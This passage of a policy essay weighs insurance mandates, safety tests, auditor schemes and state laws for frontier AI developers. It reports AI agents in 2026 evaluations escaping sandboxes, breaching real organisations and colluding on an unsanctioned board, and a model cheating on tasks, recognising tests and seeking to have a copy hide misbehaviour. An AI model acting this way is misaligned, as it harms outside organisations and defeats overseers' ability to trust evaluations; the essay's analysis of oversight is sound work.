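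If developers needed cover to get a licence, as nuclear plants do in the United States, they could not avoid the conditions by going without cover, because they could not lawfully operate. But this requires an authority with the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. It also makes the safety test much harder to administer honestly. Officials may hesitate to fail a developer, especially on ambiguous evidence, if it would lose its business rather than just a subsidy, as it would under a voluntary scheme.

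Neither a duty to insure nor a licence can require cover that nobody sells. Weil would apply his duty only to losses that private insurers can pay, and he sees public backstops and liability shared among developers as possible tools for larger losses. The state could still impose its conditions through private insurance, by reinsuring only policies that meet them and collecting its own charge with the private premium. A developer would then have to accept the conditions even if it did not value cover for losses above its assets.

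### Trout's narrow mandate

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* contains the most detailed argument about what a mandate should require. Trout did the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund it.

He first describes a mandate that he expects to fail. It would apply to many developers and to the businesses that use their models, and would require about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. It would allow exclusions and accept cover from almost any insurer. Specialist insurers would compete for the business, make little effort to model the risk and adjust their prices only after claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own captive insurers. The required insurance would mostly cover small, frequent failures, which he thinks competition and ordinary liability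 already discourage fairly well.

His alternative applies only to the few companies at the frontier and to named catastrophes. Each company would need about $2 billion or more in cover. Insurers could not exclude harms they usually refuse to cover, such as critical infrastructure failures and attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. Pure captives would not count, and every insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best.

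Insurers would probably not sell this cover unprompted. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but that supply would run out well before $2 billion. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they did not, the government could threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, which would require insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. He expects the association to charge more and do less to prevent losses than a mutual would.

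Either body would probably have a monopoly, and Trout considers this an advantage. When insurers compete, one that pays for safety research may lose the customer to a rival that did not, and he cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. With only a few customers and $2 billion at stake on each, the insurer would have to study the risk before any claims came in. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members. Developers would own it, as they own captives, but no single developer would control its board.

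In the worked example, the $2 billion is far less than the developer could pay itself, and only 1 percent of the harm from a $200 billion disaster, so it would barely change what victims received. Trout accepts that developers' inability to pay is not the main problem his mandate would solve. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He is more concerned about the race for market share, underfunded safety research and overconfident founders, and wants an outside institution with money at risk to counter them.

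An insurer would have far less reason than the public to push a developer to reduce its risk. Suppose there is a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that does $200 billion of harm, of which the insurer would pay $2 billion. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year, so halving the risk would save it $10 million a year, while the benefit to society would be $1 billion a year. This comparison understates the insurer's motive, because it must hold capital against the full $2 billion and smaller disasters would also trigger the policy. Even so, the state would probably still need a safety test of its own.

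### Objections to compulsory cover

The most immediate objection is that a mandate could halt AI development if nobody sold the required cover. Weil replies that when a developer cannot afford the premium for its practices and has to slow down, the system is working. That is a good answer when cover is expensive, but not when insurers offer none, because the law then stops careful developers along with careless ones. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". The practical remedy is to have the mutual, the association or a public insurer ready to sell policies before the mandate takes effect.

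A mandate could also entrench the largest firms. At premiums of 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, and probably more, since insurers gave those rates for smaller policies. The leading developers could pay this easily, but Cohere, a smaller developer whose annualised revenue Trout put at about $100 million in 2025, could not. Trout suggests that if the mandate extended to smaller developers, the required cover could rise with their activity. He also argues that allowing captive insurers would be worse for competition, because the largest developers would insure themselves and leave their rivals with no affordable cover.

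But the mutual creates its own competition problem. If the law required cover and only the mutual sold it, a newcomer would need the approval of an insurer that its competitors owned. Trout notes that insurers are exempt from much of US federal antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude developers arbitrarily. A newcomer that failed the mutual's safety test might still have trouble proving that the test was unfair. A right of appeal to a public body would help, though that body would need its own technical experts.

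Finally, compulsory insurance could displace direct regulation. Legislators might decide that insurers were managing the risks well enough, and the government might never build the expertise to check them. Citing cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would price AI cover in ways that encourage developers to reduce risk. Trout concedes that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This lowers the insurer's costs but keeps the company from learning how to prevent the next attack.

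Trout thinks the worry about displacement is justified, but argues that private and public rules can reinforce each other. Insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied the government to require it, as they did with airbags. The threat of government action can also keep private rules strict, but only if the government remains able to act. Weil would keep public oversight for the risks that the premium does not price. With a $2 billion policy, the premium would not price 99 percent of a $200 billion loss.

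## What a safety test for entry could check

Whether a public scheme is voluntary or mandatory, the state has to decide what counts as a careful developer before covering one. It could use any of three tests. A document test would check whether the developer has published a safety framework, meaning its own rules for testing models and for responding when one reaches a danger threshold. A conduct test would check whether the developer followed those rules. A results test would check whether its models and safeguards meet a measured standard.

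### A published framework

A document test would require the developer to submit its safety framework and perhaps the name of the executive responsible for it. Because the text is public, rivals, researchers and former employees could object, but only to what it contains. Hardly any leading developer would fail. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. The test would still keep out a newcomer that had no framework.

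A developer could game the test by writing rules too vague to break, or by withholding the important parts. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) finds that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would have a developer write both its framework and its reports, then choose what to redact under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She recommends a fixed list of contents, a schedule, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential full copy for a regulator. A public reinsurer could write all of these into its contract.

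### Rules that the developer can rewrite

None of that would stop a developer from changing the framework after it had obtained cover. For example, Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept its existing protections but moved stronger future ones, such as security against theft by a hostile state, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

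Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He accepted that the company was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself.

If public cover had depended on Anthropic's compliance with its own policy, the company could have removed its implied promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, as it did on 24 February, and still complied. Taxpayers would have lost that protection. Such a test also favours developers that promise less, because strict promises are easier to break. Williams and Freund report that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The prospect of losing public cover would give developers another reason not to declare one.

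The state could tie cover to a named version of a company's safety policy and require the state's consent to any change that weakens it. This would be better than freezing the text, because some changes add oversight. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and in April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews. Williams and Freund disliked the February rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they thought an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. The state would need advance notice of changes, because Anthropic undertakes only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. For the requirements that matter most, the state would do better to write its own minimum.

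Definitions can change too. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, roughly doubling the pace of progress. In the July version, the company clarified that steady overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, explaining that it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so an official who relied on those pages could have missed the disclosure. Anthropic is considering another update to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

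### Whether the developer follows its rules

A conduct test needs evidence from inside the company, such as dated test results, records of who approved a release, logs of what AI agents did, and complaints from staff. These records are confidential, so the public would mostly have to rely on auditors and employees, who could dispute the company's account.

Such a check can find lapses. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company judged the risk minimal, which is plausible for a three-day delay. But it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. If cover depends on a developer following its own rules,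 the developer can always get back into compliance by loosening them.

An auditor may also check the wrong thing. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers procedure, and a developer can follow every procedure and still be wrong about its models. Khan finds the same gap in OpenAI's proposal, where the yearly audit would test whether the developer complied with its own framework but not whether its reports were complete. The state would also have to specify which document a developer must comply with. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

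Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a developer has triggered one of its own rules. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that its threshold requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. An eligibility rule based on this threshold would need someone with the authority to decide whether a developer had crossed it.

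That person would need to see more than the public does. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's published review, though METR could disclose that it had. METR also wrote a longer report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that some findings behind its conclusions about risk were redacted. As a partial answer, Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, which is close to what a conduct test requires.

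### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

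A document test would have caught neither failure, because both companies had published frameworks that would have passed it. The failures came from how the companies had isolated particular test environments, which nobody can judge from a policy. A conduct auditor might have found the flaws, but only by inspecting the environments. The most direct check would be a results test of containment, in which outside specialists try to reach the internet from inside the developer's sandbox, the closed environment where its agents run.

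Calvin also complains that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its incidents were best understood as misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The distinction helps predict what a model will do next, but it matters less to a public insurer, which would owe the same money either way. All these agents did their damage during tests, before anyone could have examined the finished product. A scheme that required more testing of dangerous abilities without checking where the tests ran could cause more such accidents.

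### Measured results

For a results test, a developer would submit scores from tests of dangerous abilities, records of attempts to defeat its safeguards, and the outcome of containment checks. Other testers with access to the same model could dispute the scores by repeating the tests. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use this kind of evidence, much as cyber insurers use simulated break-ins, because AI changes so fast that records of past claims quickly go out of date.

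Some safeguards are already measurable. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system, compared its findings with theirs and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A state could use a comparison like this, but not if the company sets the target, runs the test and grades the result. Khan notes that there is not yet an agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, or progress towards systems that improve themselves.

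Even an independent measurement can fail. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

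| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If the state had required stronger safeguards for models above 24 hours, whether the requirement applied would have depended on the counting rule. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

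Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI had recorded attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. If passing a results test brought cheaper capital and public cover, a developer would have reason to train its models until the test found nothing, which could teach them to hide misbehaviour rather than stop it. METR argues that testing before release is not enough, because the evaluator needs deep access to the developer's internal systems.

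### How many unsafe developers would pass

Any test will admit some unsafe developers. Suppose that 40 percent of applicants are unsafe, and that the test passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. The unsafe share of those admitted is

(0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.12 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 18%.

The test has more than halved the proportion of unsafe developers, but almost one in five developers with public cover is still unsafe. That share depends heavily on who applies, and would be below 4 percent if only 10 percent of applicants were unsafe.

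Averages are less helpful when there are few applicants, and Khan puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If two of the five were unsafe and each had a 30 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent, assuming their results were independent. For a backstop against a single enormous loss, that probability matters more than the average.

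Retakes make the test much weaker. With three attempts, an unsafe developer's chance of passing rises from 30 percent to 66 percent, and the unsafe share of those admitted rises to about 30 percent. Requiring every applicant to pass two tests brings that share down to about 7 percent, but it also rejects 19 percent of safe developers. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons, and a model that recognises one test may well recognise another. In practice, the state would not know any of these rates, because it would seldom find out that a developer it had passed was unsafe until something went wrong.

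### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A test score alone is not enough, because the developer must also persuade an examiner that the tests can be trusted. Anthropic's old policy required something similar, an "affirmative case", once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy's only threshold for AI research is much higher. It is reached when models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or when the pace of progress doubles and automation is probably responsible for much of the increase. Even then, the policy only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety.

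Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a safety case. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This makes the argument easier to challenge than a policy, because a critic can pick out the weakest claim. If the state granted cover based on these claims, it would also know which discoveries should make it reconsider.

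A safety case is harder to pass than a document test, but a skilled writer can make a weak case persuasive, and the developer selects the evidence. The examiner must also decide how much risk is acceptable. A rating of "low" risk is of little use to an insurer without a probability, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. AI systems may also produce part of the evidence. The August report includes a section in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment, and Anthropic warns in its policy that analysis of the most capable systems must allow for manipulation by those systems. An examiner would want to know which parts of the case relied on a model's work.

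### How long a pass should last

A yearly certificate would go out of date within months. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). If the company had been certified in June, by November it would have been using three models the examiner had never seen. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the time a yearly certificate expired.

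Testing every three months would not necessarily be better. Anthropic tried it and found that its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. A combination seems more workable, with a full examination each year and a new one whenever certain events occur. The difficulty is that the developer usually learns of them first. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the clock starts only when the company makes that determination. It has also told investors that it had in the past failed to identify an acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. The state should therefore choose events that others can observe:

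| Event that reopens eligibility | Evidence beyond the developer's own judgement |
|---|---|
| Training or internal use of a much more capable model | Computing power used; date on which staff first used it |
| A model may have crossed a danger threshold | An outside evaluator's finding |
| The developer weakens its safety framework | Comparison of successive versions |
| A model enters outside systems without permission | A report from the organisation it entered |
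| A model cheats in, or recognises, a test on which the pass relied | The testers' own records |

Some developers now accept examination before release. In an essay published on 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies assess the risks of new frontier models before training them or using them internally, and that regulators could block either step if the risks were unacceptable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. OpenAI's June proposal was weaker. As Khan reads it, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline.

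A public insurer could do without the power to block new models. It could keep covering existing models and exclude each new one until it passed the test, so during a slow examination the developer could still operate the new model, but without cover. Developers would have reason to submit models early and cooperate with examiners. But someone would have to establish which model had caused a loss, which could be difficult when several models work together on the same systems, and anyone harmed by the uncovered model would still need to be paid.

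## Who audits and certifies developers

A public insurer that doesn't examine developers itself has to rely on someone else's finding that they are careful. In 2026, several American states passed laws that could create a market of private auditors to make such findings, and the federal government produced its own versions. None of these schemes ties audits to insurance, and none of the state schemes starts before October 2027.

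### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside safety audits of frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to check that it has met the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own published framework.

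No agency licenses the auditor. The only qualification the Act requires is demonstrated competence, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material deviation from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. But the audit provisions do not stop a developer from ending the contract when an audit is going badly and hiring another auditor.

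The Act requires an audit, but passing it does not protect the developer from lawsuits. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its framework and reporting rules and up to $3 million for later ones.

A backstop could not use this audit unchanged, because state officials receive the report with the developer's redactions and an insurer of last resort would need the full text. Illinois's ban on auditors having a financial interest in the developer might also disqualify insurers, the kind of auditor Weil trusts most, because an insurer that has promised to pay for a developer's accidents arguably has such an interest.

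### California

SB 813 originally offered AI developers legal protection in return for vetting. Under one draft summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The victim could have rebutted this presumption with evidence, but it would still have been valuable to a developer facing many lawsuits.

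Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed. It later passed, and the governor signed it on 9 September, but without the shield. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, not whether the developer passed, so a court would presumably want to read the results. Developers do not have to hire a verifier.

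Only a procedure for approving verifiers remains. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating organisations with expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers may pay them at market rates, but not if the payment depends on the result. The agency must also write rules for suspending or terminating verifiers, taking into account misrepresentation in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

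A companion law signed the same day covers anyone who sells audits of the AI controls that state law requires. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) makes such auditors register from 2029. Registration itself proves little, since an auditor mainly has to supply its contact details, the standards it uses and a description of its services. The rules of conduct are more useful:

- An auditor cannot examine a system that it helped to design or run.
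- It cannot assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months.
- Its report must list what it was unable to examine.
- It cannot punish an employee who reports its misconduct to the state.

The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to respond. Legislators weakened one safeguard before the law was signed. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after finishing the audit, but the signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on it. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job with the developer afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient.

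Deb (2026), who supported both bills on behalf of the philanthropic Omidyar Network, described them as a "two-tiered, voluntary framework". A backstop could accept reports only from designated verifiers, which would make the upper tier compulsory for any developer that wanted cover.

### Connecticut and the federal proposals

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, and a policy research institute must evaluate the results. Weil reports that certification would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

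Unusually, each firm applying to be a verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets for judging whether a model meets it. This lets the state compare approaches before committing to one, which seems sensible because there is little agreement on which is best. But a verifier can attract customers by defining acceptable risk loosely, unless the department refuses to approve the definition. If a public backstop relied on these certificates, taxpayers could end up covering a level of risk that a private firm had chosen.

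The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have had the federal government license and oversee the verifiers that large developers hire (DLA Piper, 2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, which had not become law by autumn 2026, keeps the licensed verifiers and would have them report to federal overseers, according to Weil. That would serve a public insurer better than the Illinois arrangement, in which the developer receives the report first.

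The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An insurer could still write the same promises into a contract, where breaking them would have consequences.

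### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already requires its insurance customers to hold a private certificate, AIUC-1. The certificate applies to AI agents, which businesses use to act on their behalf, and covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Audit firms accredited by the company check the customer's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave.

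Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage insurers across the market to treat compliance with recognised standards as evidence about a customer, and possibly as a minimum condition for cover. They also call for programmes to accredit auditors. A state that reinsured AI policies would be well placed to insist on both.

AIUC-1 itself would be the wrong test for a frontier developer, because it examines a product in use. A laboratory could get a customer-service agent certified without anyone examining the unreleased models on its own servers, and the escapes of 2026 came from models under test. A company that writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance also has a conflict of interest, because it gains when more certificates are issued. Having to pay claims would give it a reason to keep certification strict, but specialist firms of this kind often write policies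 on behalf of larger insurers, which bear most of the losses.

### The SAFETY Act

The closest model for giving companies legal protection in exchange for vetting is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which CSIS wants to adapt for AI. After the September 2001 attacks, companies that made products such as screening equipment feared that a single failure could ruin them. Congress offered them limited liability if the government approved their technology first.

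A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which vets the application with help from outside experts. The department considers whether the technology works, how large the seller's potential liability is, and whether the seller would keep the technology off the market without liability protection. If the department approves, it designates the technology and sets the amount of liability insurance the seller must carry. If the technology fails in a terrorist attack, the seller's total liability cannot exceed that amount, and victims cannot claim punitive damages.

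The Act's higher level, certification, requires a further review of whether the product performs as intended and is safe to use. A certified seller is presumed to have the government contractor defence, which often defeats a claim entirely. The victim can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application, so a seller that applied honestly keeps the protection even if it was careless afterwards.

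Copying the SAFETY Act's liability cap for AI would give developers a great deal of protection. Suppose the state required $2 billion of insurance and a certified model then caused $60 billion of damage. The insurer would pay $2 billion, the developer would pay nothing more, however rich it was, and victims would bear the other $58 billion because the Act has no public fund. A public backstop would pay the victims, but the developer would still lose nothing beyond its insurance, much as under the blanket immunity that Trout and colleagues oppose.

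Other terms of the Act would suit AI badly. Approvals normally last five to eight years, but even a yearly certificate would soon be out of date for a frontier developer. The Act's protection also depends on the Secretary of Homeland Security declaring that an act of terrorism took place, which leaves room for dispute. MGM Resorts invoked the Act after the 2017 mass shooting at its Las Vegas hotel, arguing that its security contractor held a certificate, and settled with the victims before a court ruled on the argument.

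| Scheme | Who approves the certifier | What the certifier checks | What passing brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Compliance with the Act's framework rules | Compliance with a legal duty |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | AI risks, using methods the verifier proposes | An audit that a court may consider |
| California AB 1405 | A state registry | Controls that state law requires | Nothing further |
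| Connecticut pilot | The consumer protection department | Risk levels the verifier proposes | Some help in court |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The federal government | Risk management | Compliance with a legal duty |
| White House accord | Nobody | Internal controls | Nothing enforceable |
| AIUC-1 | The company that wrote it | Agents in commercial use | Access to insurance |
| SAFETY Act | No private certifier; the government decides | Whether a technology works and is safe | Capped liability |

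### Auditors who need the developer's business

Under the state and federal verification schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay the auditor. Weil, whose essay the Institute for Law & AI also published, argues that this encourages leniency, because verifiers want to be hired again and developers can shop around for a lenient one. He compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. Illinois and California forbid payment by results, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract.

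Weil argues that a liability shield makes the problem worse, because it gives the developer a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield and less reason to reduce risk in other ways. A backstop that paid only for certified developers would have the same effect.

The idea of licensed verifiers comes partly from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets." Governments would set the safety outcomes and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Supporters respond to the charge of leniency by saying that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. Weil answers that the government would need technical expertise to spot a lenient grade, and that it would be using private verifiers because it lacks that same expertise.

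The threat of revocation is also stronger for a verifier with more clients. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients of equal value, loses one if it writes a harsh report, and loses them all if the state catches a lenient report and revokes its licence. Leniency is then profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 1/*n*. A chance of just over 2 percent is enough to deter a verifier with 50 clients, but deterring one with two clients takes more than 50 percent. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so a specialist verifier might have only one or two of them as clients, although other customers would give it more to lose.

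The state may also hesitate to remove a verifier. If only two can competently examine a frontier laboratory, removing one leaves every developer with the other. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 left large companies with four major auditors, and regulators have been reluctant to lose another.

Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of electrical products and whose tests manufacturers pay for. Weil argues that its history supports his proposal. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned, and it earned its reputation while accountable to them. Manufacturer-paid testing works today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, so they want the mark to be reliable. Much of the harm from frontier AI, however, would fall on people who never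 bought the product.

This is a strong case against auditors whose only customer is the developer, but a weaker one for relying on insurers alone once a backstop exists, because insurers don't bear the losses that the state covers. Weil himself would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A simpler remedy may be to let the developer pay for the audit but not choose the auditor.

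### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for that remedy comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm, which the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial there with 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing rules and changed several things at once for the other 233:

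- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to some plants and repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some audit firms inspected plants in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, which suggests that the problem was the incentives and not a few dishonest firms.

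Emissions in the treatment group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the other plants, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Honest audits changed how firms behaved, presumably because the regulator could punish the worst offenders once it knew who they were. This change matters more for a backstop than the honest reports do.

The trial also partly answers Weil's point about expertise. The engineers repeated only a sample of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew that any reading might be chosen. A government that could not examine five laboratories in depth might still be able to repeat a few of each auditor's tests.

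It would be unwise to expect the same results with AI. The trial made all its changes at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements had the largest effect. Chimney smoke is also easy to measure twice. An outside team could repeat an attempt to break out of a developer's sandbox, but no repeat measurement could check an auditor's judgement that a company's safety staff have enough authority.

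There are also far fewer AI developers than the hundreds of plants in Gujarat. Suppose a third of the approved auditors are lenient. If developers choose their own auditors, all of them might pick a lenient one. Under random assignment only a third would get one on average, but with five developers and independent draws, the chance that at least one does is still 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 percent. The average mattered most in Gujarat, but for a backstop, as with the entry test, even one bad certificate is a problem. The repeat checks would therefore matter even more for AI than they did for factories.

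### What the rules of a backstop would need to cover

The state should assign the auditor. A developer could object on narrow grounds, such as an auditor's ties to a rival or poor security, but not because the auditor had been strict. With so few qualified firms, assignment would often amount to rotation. Changing auditors every year would waste the months a new team needs to understand a laboratory's internal systems, so a term of perhaps three years, with no immediate renewal, seems a reasonable compromise.

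The developer can still pay for the audit. The state could add the cost to the premium and pay the auditor a fixed fee from the pool, so that the auditor never negotiates with the company it examines. The fee has to be high enough to pay for real testing. A second team should repeat some of the measurable tests, and the first auditor's pay could depend partly on how closely the results agree. For judgements that nobody can repeat, liability for false assessments, which Weil suggests, is probably the better tool, though a small auditor could not pay much in damages.

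Developers can reward lenient auditors with jobs and early access as well as fees. The contract should restore the 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit, which California dropped, and perhaps lengthen it for the auditor who signs the report. It should also specify what access the auditor gets, so that a developer can't give friendly examiners early access and make others wait. The state and the developer should receive the full report at the same time. If the audit ends early, the auditor and the developer should both have to explain why.

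Only the state should be able to dismiss an auditor, on published grounds and after a hearing. California's two laws already supply most of the wording. The contract would also have to specify what happens to a developer's cover when its auditor loses approval. Ending the cover at once would punish a company that may have done nothing wrong, and would make officials reluctant to act against any auditor. Leaving the certificate in place would leave taxpayers backing a finding that the state no longer believed. A short extension of cover, during which a second auditor repeats the most important tests, would avoid both problems, provided the state has kept another competent team available.

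## Cover tied to conduct in nuclear power, space launch, farming and flood insurance

An honest audit changes little unless a developer that fails it loses something. Four American programmes already make public cover depend on conduct. A nuclear operator or rocket company that breaks the rules can lose its licence, and a farmer who does so can lose a subsidy. If a town ignores flood rules, its residents can lose the right to buy flood insurance.

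### Nuclear power

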